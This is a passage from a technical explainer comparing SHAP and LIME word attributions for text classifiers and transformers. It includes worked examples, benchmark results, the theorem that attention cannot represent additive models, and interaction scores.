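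In a second experiment, where the correct answer was partly known, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, or removed the only sentiment word from a sentence. They then checked whether SHAP picked out the features whose activation had changed. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for removals, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that removals scored lower because they spread small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that a feature that has just become inactive contributes little to the probe's prediction for the shortened sentence, so SHAP has little to detect.

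The weak results for the linear probe may come from a mismatch between the probe and GPT-2. SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions changed GPT-2, and the probe may rely on information that GPT-2 doesn't use when it chooses the next word. Sampling error can't explain the results, because SHAP scores for a linear model can be calculated exactly. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and it scores internal features rather than words. It gives a reason not to treat SHAP scores for a probe as causal effects in the underlying model, but it doesn't measure how faithful SHAP is for text.

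### A test routine

These checks run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and a failure at one step makes the later ones hard to interpret.

1. *Check the sum.* Add the base value and the scores for each text and compare the total with the model's output on the same scale. A mismatch points to a mistake in the set-up, but a match proves little.
2. *Repeat with new seeds.* If the top words change, increase the number of model runs before testing anything else. Otherwise, a poor result could be due to sampling error.
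3. *Compare with random words.* On a few hundred texts, remove the top 20% of the words, then remove 50 random sets of the same size from each text. Report how often the top words cause the larger drop, along with the average size of both drops. With 200 texts, this takes about 10,000 model runs. A win rate near 50% means that the ranking is no better than chance.
4. *Change the removal method.* Run the same test with a method that played no part in computing the scores, such as infill if SHAP used mask symbols. Draw new random results for this method too, since the amount of damage differs. If the two win rates disagree, report both and treat the gap as uncertainty about the explanation.
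5. *Plant a rule.* For a model that follows instructions, add a code-word rule to the prompt, confirm that the model obeys it, and check whether the code word gets the top score. Include a rule with two alternative code words, because single-word rules didn't separate SHAP from leave-one-out. A classifier that takes no instructions needs a copy trained on texts in which an invented word always comes with the same label. The result then applies to the explanation method and its settings, and only indirectly to the original classifier.

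## How SHAP's attributions compare with LIME's

LIME and Kernel SHAP both run the model on masked copies of a text and fit a weighted sum to the results, but their scores for the same word can differ in size and sometimes in sign. These differences depend largely on which copies each method samples, how it weights them, and whether it requires the sum to match the model's output on the full text.

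### LIME for text, step by step

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default behaviour of LIME's text software. For a text with d distinct words, it works like this:

1. Draw a number s between 1 and d, with every number equally likely.
2. Choose s of the distinct words at random and delete them wherever they occur.
3. Run the model on the shortened text and record the probability of the class to be explained.
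4. Give the copy a weight that depends on how many words are missing.
5. Repeat until there are 5,000 copies.
6. Fit a linear surrogate by weighted ridge regression, with an intercept and one coefficient per distinct word.
7. Show the user the words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative.

The weight in step 4 comes from the cosine distance between two rows of digits: the row for the copy, with a 1 for each word that remains, and a row of ones for the full text. This distance depends only on the share of words deleted, so the weight is

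$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The width ν controls how quickly the weight falls as more words are removed. The software multiplies distances by 100, so its default width of 25 corresponds to ν = 0.25. At this width, a copy missing 10% of its words gets a weight of 0.98. The weight is 0.50 if half the words are missing, 0.02 if 90% are, and 0.0003 if the text is empty.

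Ridge regression minimizes the weighted squared errors plus a small penalty for large coefficients. With 5,000 copies and a few dozen words, the penalty hardly matters, and Mardaoui and Garreau leave it out of their analysis.

The selection in step 7 has changed since 2016. Ribeiro and colleagues originally limited the explanation to a fixed number of words, because nobody can take in hundreds of scores at once. They picked the words using the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitted those words again without a penalty. The drawback is that the displayed scores can change when the user asks for a different number of words, because the surrogate has no coefficients for the words left out.

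LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so a word that appears twice gets one score. The shap library scores each occurrence separately, which is why the two uses of "good" in the film review about cardboard sets could get such different scores.

### The two regressions side by side

| | LIME for text | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Copies drawn | Every number of deletions equally often | Sizes in proportion to the Shapley kernel |
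| Most weight per copy | Nearly complete texts | Nearly complete and nearly empty texts |
| Intercept | Fitted | Fixed at the base value |
| Output for the full text | Approximated | Matched exactly |
| Words with a score | Usually the top few | All, unless the user adds a penalty |
| Scores with unlimited copies | Depend on the chosen width | Shapley values |

LIME's weights and the Shapley kernel's differ most for copies of the text with almost every word removed. For a 20-word text, LIME gives a copy with one word missing more than 120 times the weight of a copy with one word left, while the Shapley kernel weights the two equally.

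The disagreement comes from LIME's regression, not from how LIME draws copies. LIME and Leverage SHAP both draw every coalition size equally often, but only Leverage SHAP's regression corrects for this.

### "Not bad film" under both methods

For a fair comparison, suppose both methods explain the log-odds of "positive" and mask words by deletion. LIME's formula gives a weight of 0.76 to a copy with one word missing, 0.24 to a copy with two missing and 0.0003 to the empty text. With many copies, its regression settles on these values:

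| | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| not | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| bad | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| film | 0 | −0.61 |
| Intercept | 0 | −1.16 |

LIME gives "film" one of its two largest scores, although the word doesn't affect the classifier's output. If the software displayed only those two scores, the user would see "not" and "film" but miss "bad".

LIME's scores add up to 0.99, almost exactly the real increase of 1. That is a coincidence, and it doesn't help, because the surrogate starts from an intercept of −1.16 when the classifier's output for an empty text is 0:

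| Words left in place | Classifier | SHAP's surrogate | LIME's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −1.16 |
| not | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| bad | −2 | −0.25 | −1.11 |
| film | 0 | 0 | −1.77 |
| not, bad | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| not, film | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.22 |
| bad, film | −2 | −0.25 | −1.72 |
| not, bad, film | 1 | 1 | −0.17 |

LIME's surrogate gives the full text a slightly negative score, −0.17. Every copy that LIME draws has at least one word missing, so the regression doesn't include the model's output for the complete review. Among the heavily weighted copies, the highest output is 1, for "not bad", and that copy lacks "film", so "film" appears to lower the score.

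LIME's surrogate fits much better than SHAP's on the copies that LIME weights most. Over the three copies with one word missing, its squared errors add up to 0.47, compared with 6.1 for SHAP's surrogate.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits the masked copies and showing this to the user. The usual measure is the share of weighted variation that the surrogate reproduces. Here it is fairly high, at 63%, even though the surrogate's output has the wrong sign for the text it is supposed to explain. A better check is to sum LIME's intercept and all its scores, then compare the total with the model's output.

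### The same words in a longer text

A three-word text is an extreme case, because deleting one word removes a third of it. Mardaoui and Garreau derived a formula for the scores that LIME approaches as the number of perturbed copies grows. The formula uses only the average weighted outputs with particular words present, so it also works for longer texts and for transformers.

Suppose "not bad" occurs in a review of 30 distinct words, and the classifier ignores the other 28. The formula then gives the values in the last column:

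| | SHAP, either length | LIME, 3 words | LIME, 30 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.75 |
| bad | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Each ignored word | 0 | −0.61 | −0.001 |
| Intercept | 0 | −1.16 | −1.29 |
| Surrogate's output for the full text (classifier: 1) | 1 | −0.17 | 0.67 |

The unfair blame for "film" almost disappears. The surrogate's output for the full text now has the right sign but is still too low. LIME's advantage on texts with one word missing also shrinks. Its squared errors over the 30 possible deletions total 4.7, compared with 6.1 for SHAP.

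The two methods still disagree about "bad", which SHAP counts slightly against the review and LIME counts slightly in favour. SHAP splits the joint effect of "not" and "bad", which is 3.5, equally between the two words. LIME gives each word 64% of it, because it gives more weight to copies of the review that keep most of the words, and those copies usually contain the other word too. The two shares add up to more than 100%, and the low intercept offsets part of the excess.

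LIME and SHAP give "bad" different signs because they weight the same cases differently, and neither sign is a mistake. LIME gives more weight to nearly complete reviews, where "bad" is usually added to a text that already contains "not". SHAP gives equal weight to adding "bad" when "not" is already present and when it is still absent.

Widening LIME's kernel removes the difference in the 30-word review. With an extremely large ν, all copies count equally, and the formula gives 1.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad", the same as SHAP after rounding. The two methods don't always match at this setting. When three words have a joint effect in a long text, a very wide kernel gives each word about 30% of it, while SHAP gives each a third. Still, kernel width alone can matter a lot, since "bad" changes sign between the default width and an unlimited one.

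Mardaoui and Garreau found that in an actual LIME explanation, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width, and call the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

### What the theory guarantees for LIME

LIME's limiting scores satisfy two of the four Shapley axioms from the background section, additivity and symmetry, if the software doesn't drop any words. Mardaoui and Garreau prove additivity, which means that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Symmetry holds because LIME's sampling and weights treat all words alike. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, so where LIME's scores differ from it, they must violate efficiency or the dummy axiom. They violate efficiency in the 30-word review, where they add up to 1.96 instead of 1, and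 the dummy axiom in the three-word text, where a word the model ignores gets −0.61 instead of 0.

For simple models, the violations are often harmless. Mardaoui and Garreau tested a rule that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". They ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a Yelp review of 35 distinct words. The three words in the rule scored clearly higher than the rest, with "food" highest, and the results matched the formula well. The Shapley values are 2/3 for "food" and 1/6 for each of the other two, so both methods rank the words the same way.

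For linear models on TF-IDF vectors, LIME's score for a word is approximately

$$1.36\times\text{coefficient}\times\text{TF-IDF value}$$

The factor of 1.36 arises because the software rescales each vector to length 1, so deleting words makes the remaining entries larger. The factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking. For the support vector machine in the background section, the SHAP score was the product of the same two quantities without this factor.

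The other main theorem concerns sampling error. It states how many copies are enough to bring LIME's scores close to their limit, but the required number grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and also contains the factor

$$e^{10/\nu^2}$$

At the default width, this factor alone is about 3 × 10⁶⁹, so the theorem can't justify the usual 5,000 copies. Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge that the bound becomes unreasonably large for long texts or narrow kernels. Their repeated runs are better evidence that 5,000 copies can be enough for a simple model and a text of about 30 words. For a transformer, users still have to compare results from several seeds, as they do with SHAP.

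### The experiments of 2017

Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP with experiments as well as theorems. In one experiment, they compared Kernel SHAP, LIME and the older Shapley sampling method on two decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first tree used all ten of its input features, and the second used only three of 100. For one feature in each tree, they repeated each method's estimate 200 times at every sample size.

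Kernel SHAP came close to the Shapley value with fewer model runs than the sampling method, especially when a lasso penalty was added to its regression. LIME's values could differ significantly from the Shapley values, but this doesn't show that LIME is less efficient, because it estimates a different quantity and would not reach the Shapley values with any number of runs. The trees also had no text as input, and in the BERT tests by Yang and colleagues the sampling method performed much better relative to Kernel SHAP than this experiment suggests.

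The other experiments asked people recruited online to divide the credit for a result. Thirty people divided a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. The score is 5 if a patient has only one of the two symptoms, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Another 52 people read a story about three men who together earn as many dollars as the highest number of questions any of them answers correctly. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they earned $5. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom, and $3, $2 and $0 for the three men.

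Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, which traces contributions backwards through a neural network. They plotted only the most common answer in each group, so the plot doesn't show how much individuals disagreed.

The result also depends on the question asked. People who divide $5 among three men will naturally make the shares add up to $5, a property that SHAP has and LIME lacks. But if a patient with both symptoms asks what would happen if the cough went away, the answer is that the score would rise from 2 to 5. A positive SHAP value for the cough would mislead this patient, even though it is a fair share of the credit. The study also tested plausibility on models with two or three inputs, so it can't show which method is more faithful on a transformer.

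### Deletion and insertion tests on transformers

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, tested SHAP and LIME on small versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. They mainly argue that sums of word scores suit transformers badly, but they also ran the standard removal tests. Each method used 5,000 masked texts per explanation. Besides deletion, they tested insertion, which adds the top tokens back step by step and gives a low score if the prediction recovers quickly.

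| Model and reviews | LIME, deletion (higher is better) | SHAP, deletion | LIME, insertion (lower is better) | SHAP, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, films | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| DistilBERT, films | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| GPT-2, films | 0.479 | 0.859 | 0.230 | 0.042 |
| BERT, Yelp | 0.797 | 0.859 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| DistilBERT, Yelp | 0.746 | 0.854 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
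| GPT-2, Yelp | 0.444 | 0.849 | 0.129 | 0.021 |

(One caption in the paper labels the insertion scores for film reviews as deletion scores, but the text and appendix make clear which is which.)

On film reviews, SHAP and LIME are practically tied for BERT and DistilBERT. SHAP does somewhat better in the deletion test on Yelp, and it does much better for GPT-2 on both datasets.

A weak classifier doesn't explain LIME's poor results on GPT-2. GPT-2 classified only 74% of the film reviews correctly, but on Yelp its accuracy was 88%, the same as BERT's, and LIME did just as badly there. LIME also did poorly on GPT-2 in a comparison that removes no words. Leemann and colleagues correlated each method's scores for film reviews with word weights from a simple word-counting classifier. LIME's correlations were 0.69 for DistilBERT and 0.62 for BERT, slightly above SHAP's 0.62 and 0.55. For GPT-2,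 LIME's correlation was only 0.21, while SHAP's was 0.56.

The cause is unclear. Both methods fit a sum to the same model, so interactions between words can't be the whole explanation. LIME may not fail on every model of GPT-2's type, but a deletion test is worth running before using it on one.

SHAP doesn't always outperform LIME on these tests. On a small neural network that used TF-IDF vectors instead of attention, LIME's deletion score was 0.948 and SHAP's was 0.802.

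Leemann and colleagues also removed up to ten random tokens and tested how well each explanation predicted the size of the change in the model's output. LIME and SHAP had similar errors. A surrogate designed for transformers, which assigns two numbers to each token, cut the error by up to 70% compared with the best of the other methods.

LIME was faster than SHAP. With 5,000 masked texts per explanation on a small BERT-type model, LIME took 3.9 seconds and SHAP took 11.6. With 1,000 on BLOOM, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, LIME took 15.7 seconds and SHAP took 25.0. Both methods used the same number of masked texts, so the difference probably comes from the software and the way it builds the masked texts, and a different implementation could narrow it.

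### Benchmarks that disagree

Two benchmarks from 2025 compare the methods on film reviews and reach opposite conclusions about which one agrees better with people.

Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, applied eight explanation methods to XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, and averaged the results over a full dataset of film reviews. They used Partition SHAP. LIME did better on three of the four faithfulness measures:

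| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.089 | 0.118 | SHAP |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.002 | 0.047 | LIME |
| Performance after masking the top tokens | 0.488 | 0.515 | LIME |
| Performance after dropping the top tokens | 0.920 | 0.947 | LIME |
| Agreement with people (precision and recall) | 0.249 | 0.290 | SHAP |

The "soft" measures blur the tokens' vectors at random instead of removing whole tokens. The two performance measures track how well the classifier does without the top-ranked tokens, so lower is better. The differences are small, and the benchmark includes neither random scores nor confidence intervals, so LIME's three wins are only weak evidence in its favor.

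People marked whole phrases in this dataset, and Partition SHAP often gives neighbouring tokens the same score when it reaches its limit on model runs. It would then highlight phrases whether or not the classifier treated them as units. This grouping could well explain why SHAP agrees better with people than the other seven methods, which all scored between 0.245 and 0.256 on this measure.

Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, found the reverse. They explained the predictions of five transformers, from TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge, on film reviews and tweets. Three machine-learning experts ranked the important words in 100 texts from each dataset. On film reviews, LIME's agreement with the experts ranged from 0.70 to 0.97, and SHAP's from 0.41 to 0.66. LIME also scored higher on tweets, except with the base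 version of BERT, where it scored 0.47 and SHAP 0.57.

A score of 0.97 is surprisingly high, because under the paper's definition a word counts only if it has the same rank in both lists. Even different experts would rarely rank the words of a long review so similarly. This and the contrary result from *EvalxNLP* make it hard to say which method is more plausible.

Mersha and colleagues also rated LIME as more robust than SHAP because its scores changed less when they slightly altered the text. For DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews, the average change was 0.009 for LIME and 0.214 for SHAP. This measure depends on the scale of the scores, so a method that divided all its scores by ten would look ten times as robust. Some of the alterations also removed or replaced important words, and a faithful explanation should change when that happens. The benchmark doesn't test how removing the top-ranked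 words affects the prediction, so it provides little evidence about faithfulness.

*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) trains a small network to predict LIME's and SHAP's scores from BERT's internal vectors, so explaining a new text requires no masked copies. For each of four tasks, including fake news and depression detection, the training data came from roughly 400 sentences per class, scored separately with LIME and SHAP.

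The paper's abstract reports more than 92% agreement with both methods, while its introduction gives the figure as "up to 92%". Neither figure shows that LIME and SHAP agree with each other, because a network trained on either method's scores will resemble that method, however much the two differ. The paper also reports that removing the top words chosen by any of the three methods reduced BERT's accuracy by similar amounts, which can happen even when the methods choose different words.

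### When two explanations of one text conflict

Users who run several explanation methods often get contradictory answers for the same text, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, a software library for comparing explanations, give a striking example. A version of XLM-RoBERTa trained for sentiment read the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" and missed the joke, giving it a 92% probability of being positive. These are the scores for "positive":

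| Token | Partition SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 |

According to SHAP, the two uses of "great" caused the mistake. According to LIME, they counted against it, and "nap" did the most to make the model classify the sentence as positive. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.93, so the methods put the tokens in nearly opposite orders. Someone trying to fix the model would reach opposite conclusions depending on which method they used.

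SHAP did much better than LIME on the faithfulness tests. Its comprehensiveness was 0.41, against 0.01 for LIME, and its sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.09, against 0.53. LIME's scores correlated negatively with leave-one-out (−0.33). Attanasio and colleagues conclude that the model overreacts to "great" whatever the context, which fits these results.

But the example is better evidence about one run of the software than about LIME in general. Different weights can change the sign of the attribution for a word whose effect depends on its neighbour, such as "bad" in "not bad". They are unlikely to reverse the order of the attributions across a whole sentence if "great" pushes the output up in most contexts. Seven tokens have only 128 coalitions, so including all of them in the calculation would have ruled out sampling error. The second comparison, on posts labelled as hate speech,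 also favoured SHAP on faithfulness, but it covered only ten texts.

A disagreement becomes informative once the two methods answer the same question. With default settings, they often don't:

1. *Match the output.* LIME's text software explains a probability, while SHAP users may have chosen log-odds. Use one scale and one class for both.
2. *Match the parts.* Compare words with words, and add up SHAP's scores for repeated words if LIME has combined them. As with tokens within a word, the sum is not always the score that the combined part would get.
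3. *Match the removal method.* LIME deletes words, while the shap library's text masker usually inserts mask symbols, so the two methods may be using different value functions.
4. *Repeat each method with new seeds.* If LIME disagrees with itself as much as with SHAP, more masked copies are needed before the comparison means anything.
5. *Turn off word selection.* A word that is missing from LIME's list may have a score just below the cut-off.

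The difference that remains after these steps comes from the regressions themselves, mainly from the weights and SHAP's two constraints. In "not bad film", it was 0.30 for both "not" and "bad", and 0.61 for "film". It usually occurs when a word's effect depends on other words. Running the model on the text with and without each of two such words shows how they interact.

For a short text, most of the comparison between SHAP and LIME takes no extra model runs. Once the software has recorded the model's output for every coalition, it can fit both methods' regressions to the same outputs. Any difference between the scores then cannot come from masking or sampling.

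### When to use which

SHAP is the better choice when the scores will be used in further calculations. SHAP scores add up to a known total, so a user can say what share of the change in log-odds comes from one sentence, or subtract the scores for one class from those for another. Sums of LIME scores have no fixed meaning, because the fitted intercept absorbs part of the effect. If the calculation is exact, SHAP also always gives a score of zero to a word that never affects the model's output under the chosen masking. In an audit, a misleading nonzero score for a word such as "film" could send people looking for a bias that doesn't exist.

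The GPT-2 results are another reason to prefer SHAP for models of that type, at least until a deletion test shows that LIME works on the model being explained.

LIME works well for quickly finding the few most influential words, especially with BERT-type classifiers, where it did about as well as SHAP on film reviews in a third of the time. Its weighting is also reasonable for studying small edits to an otherwise complete text, such as which words an editor might cut from a complaint without changing how a classifier sorts it. Neither surrogate is necessary for finding the effect of deleting one particular word, because leave-one-out measures that effect exactly with a single extra run.

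Anyone who relies on LIME should repeat the explanation with a narrower and a wider kernel and report an attribution's sign only if it stays the same.

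## What a score per word can and cannot tell the reader

It is easy to read a SHAP score as the amount by which the output would change without the word. For a model that simply adds up separate effects, this reading is correct. For "not bad film", it gives wrong answers for both of the words that matter:

| Word | SHAP score | Fall in log-odds when the full text loses the word | Change in log-odds when an empty text gains the word |
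|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1.25 | 3 | −0.5 |
| bad | −0.25 | 1.5 | −2 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting "bad" lowers the log-odds by 1.5, from 1 to −0.5, and changes the label from positive to negative. A reader might instead expect the review to look slightly more positive without "bad", because the word scores −0.25. That score is an average over contexts, and here it is the mean of the last two columns because "film" has no effect.

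Such an average can hide a word's effect completely. Suppose the log-odds with "bad" but without "not" were −1.5 instead of −2. "Bad" would then score 0, like "film", although the classifier would still not label the review positive without it. A score of zero can mean either that a word never matters or that its effects cancel out.

A score doesn't predict the effect of a stronger word either. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give a numerical example with the model

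$$f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$$

Suppose a model outputs 2 − (x − 1)², where x is its only feature and has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is then 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x has a Shapley value of 2. Although this score is positive, raising x further would lower the output, because 2 is the maximum. Likewise, a positive score for "cheap" in a hotel review doesn't mean that "dirt-cheap" would score higher. The reader can check by running the model on the edited review.

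### The model, not the world

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of claims from applied papers that attributions don't support without strong extra assumptions: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that one feature matters more than another for the phenomenon itself.

Their objection to the first claim is too broad for text. Masking a word changes the model's input, so the difference between the two outputs is a causal effect on the model. The SHAP score averages such effects over many masked texts. It doesn't measure any effect outside the model. In the stroke note discussed earlier, "ambulance" raised the predicted probability that the patient needed immediate care, but arriving by ambulance didn't make the patient's condition urgent.

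The scores also describe only one trained model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a model retrained 20 times with different random seeds. SHAP ranked income as the top factor in about half of the resulting models and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half. The two features carry overlapping information, so training can produce models that rely mainly on either one. The paper states that SHAP is not at fault, because it computes the right values for each model, and recommends averaging over several models to learn about the data. Likewise, a high score for "refund" in one complaint classifier is weak evidence that refunds matter more than a closely related topic.

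### Why attention does not add up words

Leemann and colleagues prove that transformers can't represent additive models, apart from trivial cases. An additive model gives each token a weight and sums the weights, as SHAP's surrogate does. Their proof uses texts made of one repeated word, such as "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on:

1. Attention gives a token a weighted average of the vectors in the text, with weights that sum to 1. If the text has k copies of "perfect", each copy gets a weight of 1/k.
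2. All copies have the same vector, so their average is that vector, whatever k is.
3. The token from which the classifier reads its answer also starts with the same vector in every one of these texts.
4. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input each time and produces the same output.

An additive model's output would change with every extra copy of the word, unless the word had a weight of zero. This contradiction proves the theorem for one layer. With more layers, the vectors at all positions remain identical after each layer, so the same argument applies. The trivial exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

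A four-layer BERT model behaved almost exactly as the theorem predicts:

| Text | BERT's score |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

Giving each word a different weight in each position doesn't help. "Perfect" would need a weight of 0 in second position, and "worst" would need −2.6 in first position, so "worst perfect" would get −2.6 instead of 0.0. (The paper gives the sum as 2.6, which is the result for the opposite order.)

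### What the proof leaves out

The proof omits position embeddings, the numbers that real transformers add to each token's vector to record its place in the text. With them, two copies of "perfect" no longer have identical vectors. The proof also treats BERT's special classification token as an ordinary word, although BERT places it at the start of every text. If attention weights all tokens equally, one copy of "perfect" gets half the total weight and the special token gets the other half. Two copies together get two thirds, and three get three quarters. The output can therefore change with each repetition.

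Leemann and colleagues reply that later layers would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and that there are far too many texts for a network of realistic size. This argument isn't conclusive, because a network doesn't have to memorize each text. Suppose attention averages equally over the special token and n words. One part of the result can hold the sum of the word weights, divided by n + 1, and another can hold 1/(n + 1). Dividing the first by the second gives the sum. A feed-forward layer can approximate that division for texts of limited length.

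The theorem also depends on the texts having different lengths. If SHAP replaces absent words with mask symbols, all masked copies of a sentence have the same length. An equal average over n tokens is then their sum divided by a constant, which is additive. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a perfect additive surrogate for one sentence under this masking.

The experiments are better evidence about real models. Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words, each with a fixed weight, and drew labels from the summed weights. They trained unmodified transformers, including position embeddings, on these texts. The transformers' output stayed almost constant however many times "perfect" was repeated, while an ordinary feed-forward network came close to the correct sum. Long runs of "perfect" were very rare in the training texts, so this was a severe test. But an additive model also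 fitted the transformers' outputs poorly on new texts similar to the training texts.

### SLALOM: two numbers per token

To replace the additive surrogate, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It gives each token a value v and an importance s, and predicts the log-odds as a weighted average of the values:

$$F(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

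A token's value is the output for that token on its own. Its importance determines how much that value counts when other tokens are present. Only differences in importance between tokens matter, so the method fixes the sum of the importances.

In the BERT example, SLALOM gives "perfect" a value of 2.5 and "worst" a value of −2.6, with equal importance. It then predicts 2.5 for "perfect perfect" and −0.05 for "worst perfect", close to BERT's 2.5 and 0.0. A single score per word can't separate value from importance. In one real review, for example, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

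The software fits SLALOM to thousands of model outputs. One version uses random pairs of tokens from the text, and a slower one uses copies of the text with up to five tokens missing. In theory, running the model on each token alone gives the values, and running it on pairs gives the relative importances, so twenty distinct tokens would need only 39 runs. The software doesn't use this procedure because it is numerically unstable.

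The slower version produced the fidelity result mentioned in the comparison with LIME, an error up to 70% lower in predicting the effect of removing random tokens. The next-best method was relevance propagation. Part of this advantage probably comes from training on copies that resembled the test texts, whereas SHAP's surrogate also has to fit copies with nearly everything missing. A fairer comparison would include an additive model fitted to the same lightly shortened texts.

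SLALOM's advantage also varied between models. These are the mean squared errors on texts from the ten-word dataset, for transformers with two layers:

| Surrogate | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per word | 0.284 | 0.248 |
| One weight per word and position | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| SLALOM | 0.099 | 0.222 |

SLALOM fitted BERT much better than the additive models did, but on GPT-2 it was only slightly better than a model with one weight per word. The middle row overstates the problem with additive models, because a surrogate with a weight for each position can always reproduce one with a single weight per word. Its larger error must therefore come from how the researchers fitted it.

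SLALOM can't represent negation either, because its output is a weighted average of the words' values and so always lies between the smallest and largest of them. On their own, "not" and "bad" have log-odds of −0.5 and −2, so SLALOM must score "not bad" between those numbers, but the classifier in the running example gives it 1. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

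### Shapley values do not need an additive model

The Shapley formula works for any value function, so the theorem is less damaging to SHAP than it seems. The formula divides the difference between two outputs among the words, whether or not the model is additive. Leemann and colleagues themselves show how to compute Shapley values for SLALOM, which is not additive.

Suppose the base value is 0 and a model outputs 2.5 for "perfect perfect", whether one copy or both are present. Each copy then has a Shapley value of 1.25, which divides the credit fairly because the copies are interchangeable. But this value is a bad predictor of the effect of removing one copy, since the output stays at 2.5.

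In another experiment in the paper, on the ten-word dataset, "perfect" had a true weight of 1.5. SHAP's scores for BERT and GPT-2 were above this in short runs of "perfect" and below it in long ones, as expected when a nearly constant output is divided among more and more copies. The scores differed from the true weight because SHAP described the behaviour of the transformers, which had not learned the rule in the data.

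The theorem therefore undermines the use of SHAP scores to predict the outputs for other versions of a text, but not their use as shares of a known total. The scores can still rank words well. In the insertion test, SHAP and the best version of SLALOM had the same average score, 0.032.

### Scores for pairs of words

Interaction scores show what a single score per word averages away. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) defines the methods that produce them as those that can give a nonzero score to a group of two or more features. Delaunay's calculation for two code words extends to any pair of words i and j, with the words in S already present:

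$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over the possible sets S. For "not" and "bad", there are only two, and each has a weight of 1/2:

- Without "film", the interaction is 1 − (−0.5) − (−2) + 0 = 3.5.
- With "film", it is also 1 − (−0.5) − (−2) + 0 = 3.5.

The average for "not" and "bad" is 3.5, and both pairs that contain "film" score 0. Subtracting half of the interaction from each word's Shapley value gives the words' separate effects, −0.5 for "not" and −2 for "bad". These effects and the pair's 3.5 add up to 1.

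With pair scores, the explanation no longer misleads the reader about the effect of deleting a word. Deleting "bad" removes the word's own score of −2 and the pair's score of 3.5, so the log-odds fall by 1.5. In the running example, the surrogate with pair scores reproduces all eight outputs exactly. A real transformer may also have effects that involve three or more words, which pair scores can only approximate.

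A pair score can be positive even when the pair is unfavourable. In "This movie was terrible and boring", suppose "terrible" and "boring" each lower the log-odds by 1.5, and both together also lower them by 1.5. The interaction is −1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 1.5, which is positive because the two words repeat each other.

shapiq computes such scores for DistilBERT and draws them as a network, with words as points and interactions as connecting lines. Its example sentence of six words has 15 pairs, so the explanation contains 21 scores instead of six. The numbers grow quickly. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, far too many to estimate or read one by one.

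Methods for longer texts therefore search for the few interactions that matter. SPEX assumes that most interactions are negligible and uses signal processing techniques to find the large ones. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked texts, then extracts interactions from the trees. Neither method is reliable if many interactions are important.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that one score per feature can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. The phrase "not bad" would then get a single score of 1. This is easier to read than two scores and an interaction, but it requires knowing which words belong together.

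### Are Shapley values the right kind of explanation?

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are a poor general measure of feature importance, even when calculated exactly. Some of their arguments are mathematical, and others concern what people want from an explanation.

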